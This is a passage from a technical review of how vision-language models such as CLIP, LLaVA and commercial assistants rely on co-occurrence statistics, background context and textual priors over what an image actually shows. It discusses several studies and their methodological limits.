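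Larger models were only slightly less affected. Among four CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, the gap on the generated images was 14.8 points for the smallest and 13.4 for the largest.

Training on edited photographs worked much better, but only when the test images were also edited photographs. Qu and Xie fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet while pasting objects into the training images, and the gap on new images of this kind fell from 10 points to 1. On the generated scenes, this model depended on PMI about as much as one fine-tuned on unedited photographs. It may have learned to ignore small cut-outs rather than to recognise objects independently of their surroundings. In another paper on these experiments, *Worse Together*, Qu and Xie call fine-tuning on a broad range of PMI values a promising strategy. The lack of improvement on generated scenes is a reason to expect less from it, at least with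 pasted objects.

What CLIP learns about individual objects carries over to some extent to new pairs of them. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) searched image collections for combinations of objects that never occurred together in the pretraining data. They could accurately predict CLIP's performance on these combinations from how often the individual objects occurred in pretraining. However, Qu and Xie's results show that the pairing also matters.

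### Models that answer questions about images

Many vision-language models connect an image encoder to a large language model, so that they can answer questions in words. LLaVA, an open model of this kind, uses CLIP as its encoder. Qu and Xie trained a version of LLaVA with the CLIP model from LAION-400M and also tested the public version, which uses OpenAI's CLIP. For each question, they averaged the PMI of all word pairs in the question and its correct answer. The table gives the accuracy gap between the 5% of questions with the highest average and the 5% with the lowest:

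| | LAION encoder: gap in points | Correlation | OpenAI encoder: gap in points | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA (questions about text in images) | 15 | 0.70 | 10 | 0.76 |
| VQAv2, open questions | 15 | 0.62 | 13 | 0.73 |
| VQAv2, yes-or-no questions | 4 | 0.80 | – | – |

Qu and Xie attribute these gaps to the image encoder, but some of the difference may come from the language model. When the average PMI is high, the correct answer usually goes with the words in the question. If the question is what a man on a beach is carrying and the answer is "surfboard", a language model has a good chance of guessing it without the picture. Repeating the test without images, or with an encoder trained without captions, would help to separate the two effects.

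Qu and Xie also found that, on VQAv2 questions whose correct answer is "yes", LLaVA answered "yes" more often when the words in the question had a high PMI, with a correlation of 0.77. They interpret this as LLaVA tending to say "yes" to any familiar combination, whatever the image shows. Better recognition of familiar combinations would produce the same pattern, so the result would be more convincing alongside the correlation for questions whose correct answer is "no".

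### A survey of 194 models

Qu and Xie changed little besides the size of the model. Testing whether other design choices matter more would require a broader comparison, on test sets where the groups are known. CounterAnimal, an early test set for CLIP that Wang, Lin and colleagues published in 2024, compares animals in likely and unlikely environments. Qu and Xie cite it as evidence that models trained on web-scale data still rely on spurious attributes.

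*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public CLIP-type models with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. Between them, the models were trained on 24 datasets, which range in size from 13 million to 12.8 billion images. All the tests used zero-shot classification.

The two tests were CelebA, where gender is the spurious attribute for hair colour, and UrbanCars, which has two spurious attributes. Each UrbanCars image shows a car pasted onto an urban or country background, with a second object that fits one of the settings, such as a traffic light or a cow. The task is to tell urban cars (compact cars, sports cars and sedans) from country cars (trucks, jeeps and pickups). Two types of car, two backgrounds and two types of object give eight groups. The hardest cases include a pickup next to a traffic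 light on a city street, where the background and the object both lead to the wrong answer.

The survey uses Spearman correlations, which compare the ranking of models on two measures and run from −1 to 1:

| Correlation with | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training images | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
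| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Model size predicted ImageNet accuracy well but had almost no relationship with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. ImageNet accuracy was not a much better predictor of worst-group accuracy. Two models with ImageNet accuracies of 83.1% and 83.0% had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2% on UrbanCars.

The figure of 0.05 depends partly on the wording of the prompts. When Sarridis and colleagues used the 80 standard ImageNet prompt templates, the correlation between model size and UrbanCars accuracy rose to 0.19. That is still weak, but unlikely to be chance with 194 models. The survey marks a correlation of the same size, for image resolution, as significant at the 1% level. With these prompts, the correlation between the number of training images and accuracy was 0.49, still stronger than the correlation for model size.

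### Does making a model larger hurt?

Large models also tend to be newer and have better training data, so Sarridis and colleagues found 11 sets in which the models differed only in size. Comparing every smaller model with every larger one in its set gave 26 comparisons. The larger model had higher ImageNet accuracy in 25 of them, with an average gain of 2.6 points. On the worst UrbanCars group, the larger model did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, and the average change was −4.2 points.

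This average is a poor basis for concluding that size does harm, because the individual results vary so much. These are three of the sets:

| Model type and training data | Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 72.8, 48.8, 70.0, 78.4 |
| CLIPA, DataComp-1B | 52.8, 79.2, 58.4 |
| SigLIP2, WebLI-10B | 82.4, 34.4, 50.4 |

Accuracy rose from the smallest to the largest model in four sets, fell in six and stayed the same in one. Five of the six declines were in SigLIP and SigLIP2, two related families from Google, so the cause may be specific to those models.

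Such swings can also have causes other than shortcuts. In zero-shot classification, a model can favour one class because that class's prompts happen to fit the images better. If it favours "country", it will misclassify many sedans on every background, and worst-group accuracy will fall even if the background has no influence. Thresholds chosen at one hospital caused a similar problem at another.

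A comparison between groups of images is less open to this objection, because each group contains both types of car, so a general preference for one class would not explain a difference between groups. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when the background and the second object both matched the car, but only 0.16 when both conflicted with it. Sarridis and colleagues conclude that larger models become better mainly at using context. The correlation between the number of training images and accuracy was 0.53 when both matched and 0.54 when both conflicted, so more data went with higher accuracy whether or not the context was misleading.

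Finer detail also seemed to help on UrbanCars. Increasing the width of a vision transformer's image patches from 16 to 32 pixels lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 6.8 points in seven matched comparisons. On CelebA, the same change raised it by 1.6 points. The effect may have differed because a traffic light is a small part of a street scene, while hair fills much of a portrait.

### Curated training data

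The survey also credits curation, meaning the selection of image-caption pairs for quality or balance. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group. Models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which is of similar size and which Sarridis and colleagues class as unfiltered, averaged 54.1%. They attribute the difference of 25 points to curation alone, but other rows of their results do not support that:

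| Training data | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFNDR-2B (curated, with reinforcement) | 78.4 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| DFN-2B (curated) | 79.9 | 73.3 | 62.8 |
| LAION-2B (loosely filtered) | 71.8 | 76.0 | 62.2 |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B (unfiltered) | 75.0 | 77.7 | 54.1 |
| MetaCLIP2-2.5B (curated) | 77.4 | 84.2 | 49.7 |
| DataComp-1B (filtered) | 77.3 | 81.1 | 62.0 |
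| CommonPool-1B (unfiltered) | 54.0 | 52.7 | 62.0 |

MetaCLIP2-2.5B is also curated, but models trained on it did worse on UrbanCars than models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B. DFNDR-2B extends the filtering method behind DFN-2B with "reinforcement", which adds captions and other outputs from existing models to the training data. Models trained on DFN-2B averaged 62.8%, so about 16 of the 25 points could come from the reinforcement or from the design of the models trained on DFNDR-2B.

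DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B allow a closer comparison because they come from the same project, but only DataComp-1B is filtered. Models trained on DataComp-1B had much higher average accuracy on ImageNet and on the worst CelebA group, but the UrbanCars averages were identical. The averages cover different mixtures of models, so this comparison is also inconclusive, but it suggests that the benefit of curation depends on how the data is selected and which shortcut is tested.

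On CelebA's worst group, SigLIP models averaged 87.0% accuracy, compared with 44.9% in the earlier results for networks trained on CelebA in the ordinary way. A zero-shot model is not trained on CelebA's labels, so it cannot learn to associate blond hair with women from the shortage of blond men in that dataset. Any such association must come from its pretraining data.

These tests don't isolate the effect of language, because all 194 models learned from captions. The comparisons of models trained on the same images with and without language are better evidence of that effect.

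Surveys like this one also cover only the groups that someone has thought to label. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) searches for associations that nobody has specified. Its program finds the images that a model ranks highest for a query, then uses another model to caption these images and the rest of the collection. It lists what appears more or less often in the captions of the top images than in the other captions. With the query "good" and a collection of faces, one model ranked smiling faces unusually high. Of 15 associations that could be checked on a second collection, 14 had the same direction in both.

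A captioning model has biases of its own, but Parent and colleagues prove that these need not matter. Suppose the captions mention a thing in a share α of the images that contain it and a share β of those that do not. The expected difference between the top images and the whole collection is then

observed difference = (α − β) · true difference,

which has the right sign whenever α is larger than β. The proof assumes that α and β are the same for the top images as for the others. If the captioning model mentions smiles more readily in the kind of picture that the tested model prefers, the program could report an association that does not exist.

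### How reporting bias skews text

The language model inside a vision-language model learns from text, where the joint distribution of things and their properties differs from that in photographs. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, found that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in a large collection of digitised books, or about 4.3 times as frequent. Because of reporting bias, the frequency of a colour in text is the product of two factors:

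frequency of "[colour] banana" ∝ (share of bananas with that colour) · (how readily writers mention it).

If nine bananas in ten were yellow and the tenth green, writers would have to mention green about 39 times as readily as yellow to produce this ratio. How often a color appears in such phrases depends on both how common the color is and how readily writers mention it. A model that learns only from these phrases cannot separate the two, so it cannot work out how common each color is. More text of the same kind would only improve its estimate of the combined effect.

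To measure the effect, Paik and colleagues asked crowd workers how often 521 common objects appear in each of 11 colours. In the book collection, a colour came directly before the object's name in 5.6% of cases for objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and in 20.3% of cases for objects that can have any colour, such as shirts. Text therefore contains less information about an object's colour when that colour is predictable.

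Paik and colleagues then tested three families of language models from that time, including GPT-2. The colours these models predicted matched the frequencies in text more closely than they matched the workers' ratings. CLIP's text encoder, which was trained on captioned images, was less biased, but still biased. This is evidence that images can correct a skew in text. However, these models are now old, and newer language models were trained on far more text, including many direct statements that bananas are yellow.

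Reporting bias also affects how Qu and Xie's results should be interpreted, because they count words in captions rather than objects in images. A caption for a picture of breakfast may omit the table, which would make "breakfast" and "table" look less related than they are. Such errors are more likely to weaken the correlation between PMI and accuracy than to create it.

### When the usual answer overrides the picture

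Text also contains many correct general facts, such as the number of legs on a chicken. These become a problem when a picture shows an exception. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a third leg to a bird or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They then put neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", to five commercial models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

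All five answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, they averaged 17.05%:

| Altered pictures | Accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.1 |
| Car and shoe logos | 6.1 |
| National flags with a star or stripe added or removed | 9.3 |
| Chess positions with a piece missing or replaced | 26.3 |
| Game boards with a row or column added or removed | 2.3 |
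| Optical illusions, original and altered | 50.9 |
| Grids with one cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4 |

The questions about illusions have two possible answers, so 50.9% is no better than guessing. Without them, the average would be 11.4%.

A wrong count could also mean that a model cannot count well. The perfect scores on unaltered pictures do not rule this out, since a model can give the right number of legs on a dog without using the picture. Vo and colleagues therefore measured how often the models gave the answer that would be right for the familiar version, which was 75.7% of the time. This supports their explanation, but less strongly than it seems to, because many of the alterations change a number by exactly one, so a model that miscounts by one will often give the familiar answer by accident.

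Other results are harder to explain by poor counting alone. Adding the subject's name, such as "Adidas", to the picture lowered accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points, although the stripes were just as visible. A simple classifier could also count the legs with 95.3% accuracy from the features of image encoders. These encoders must have come from other models, because those of the five commercial models are not public, but the result suggests that the necessary information can reach the language model and go unused. In networks trained on grids of shapes and colours, the features similarly contained the right information, but the final step misused it.

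Removing the background raised accuracy from 17.1% to 38.1% and cut the share of familiar answers from 75.7% to 35.1%. Vo and colleagues conclude that the background prompts the models to give the familiar answer. Counting is also easier without a background, which could explain some of the gain in accuracy.

The models also made these errors on grids that they could not have memorised, because Vo and colleagues invented them for the test. In one example, the number of circles per cell increases steadily towards the centre, but a single cell has one too few. The models gave the number that fitted the pattern 43.5% of the time. Any strong regularity can apparently override a detail, whether the regularity comes from pretraining or from the rest of the picture.

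Several remedies did little. Asking the models to check their answers or to rely only on the image raised accuracy slightly, and showing them examples of altered pictures did not help. On some of the questions, longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40%, but even longer reasoning lowered it again. Letting o4-mini crop and enlarge the image raised its accuracy by only 1.9 points, partly because it used these tools on fewer than a third of the questions. Two models trained to count reached 36.0%. In two families of open models, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones.

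These scores are not error rates for everyday use, because the test consists almost entirely of exceptions. This is the same change in label frequencies that makes a Waterbirds classifier fail. Real birds almost never have three legs, so a photograph that seems to show a three-legged bird more likely shows a second bird behind the first. By Bayes' rule, a model should require very clear evidence before answering "three", which makes it more accurate on ordinary photographs. However, the models gave the usual answer even when the extra leg was clearly visible. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

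### Expectations from the surrounding words

Vo and colleagues had to create their exceptions with image editors, whereas *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used existing pictures with captions whose wording suggests the wrong answer. In one picture, women are playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball nearby. The model has to complete the sentence "Some women are playing __ on the beach", and the words alone suggest "volleyball".

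For each sentence, they first recorded the model's guess without the image and calculated

linguistic prior = p(guess) / [p(guess) + p(correct word)].

The score is 0.5 if the text makes both words equally likely and close to 1 if it makes the guess much more likely. Across 2,839 sentences, all five open models tested (4 billion to 12 billion parameters) gave fewer correct completions when the score was higher.

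Part of this relationship follows from how the score is defined. If the model's guess without the image is already the correct word, the two probabilities are the same and the score is exactly 0.5, normally its minimum. The model will usually keep this answer when it gets the image. Low scores therefore include the sentences the model can complete without the image, and these would produce a negative relationship even if a strong expectation never overrode the image.

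A narrower comparison avoids some of this problem. Fang, Chen and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about each image, including whether the women were playing soccer and whether they were playing volleyball, and selected the cases where a model answered all of them correctly. Even in these cases, all five models were less accurate on the original sentence when the linguistic prior was 0.99 or more, by 1.8 to 7.8 points. These differences rest on few errors, however. The largest, for example, is between 42 correct answers out of 43 and 89 out of 99.

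Fang, Chen and colleagues also reworded captions to weaken the expectation without changing what the caption described, for instance from "holding up to her" to "holding in front of her". Some completions changed after the rewording. They selected these examples to show that the effect can occur, so the examples do not indicate how common it is. The rewording might also have affected the answers in some way other than by weakening the expectation.

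When a model kept a wrong guess despite the image, it usually still correctly answered "yes" when asked whether someone was playing soccer (64% to 93% of cases, depending on the model) and whether it was the women (74% to 89%). But it correctly answered "no" to false alternatives, such as women playing volleyball, in only 16% to 30% of cases. A model that tends to answer "yes" would produce much the same results. Qu and Xie suspected that LLaVA has this tendency for words that often go together, such as "women", "volleyball" and "beach".

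Fang, Chen and colleagues report that stronger models more often use the image to correct a misleading expectation, and suggest that future tests will need harder conflicts. Vo and colleagues found that larger models did so less often in two model families. The tests differ in that soccer and volleyball are easy to tell apart once a model attends to the right people, while a fifth leg barely changes how a dog looks. A larger model may be better at resolving the first kind of conflict and still have a stronger expectation about the second.

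### More recent commercial models

Vo and colleagues found similarly poor and biased results with GPT-5 and Grok 4, which came out after the five models in their main test. According to the technology news site The Decoder, researchers in another study gave Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the pictures. The models still reached 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average.

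These results mean that a model can guess the answers to many of the questions from their wording or from general knowledge, not that it ignores an image when it has one. Similarly, the most frequent predicate for a pair of objects was often correct in scene graphs. A model can therefore score well on these benchmarks while failing on the unusual cases that require it to look at the image. The newest models in these tests date from late 2025, so their error rates may not apply to current models.
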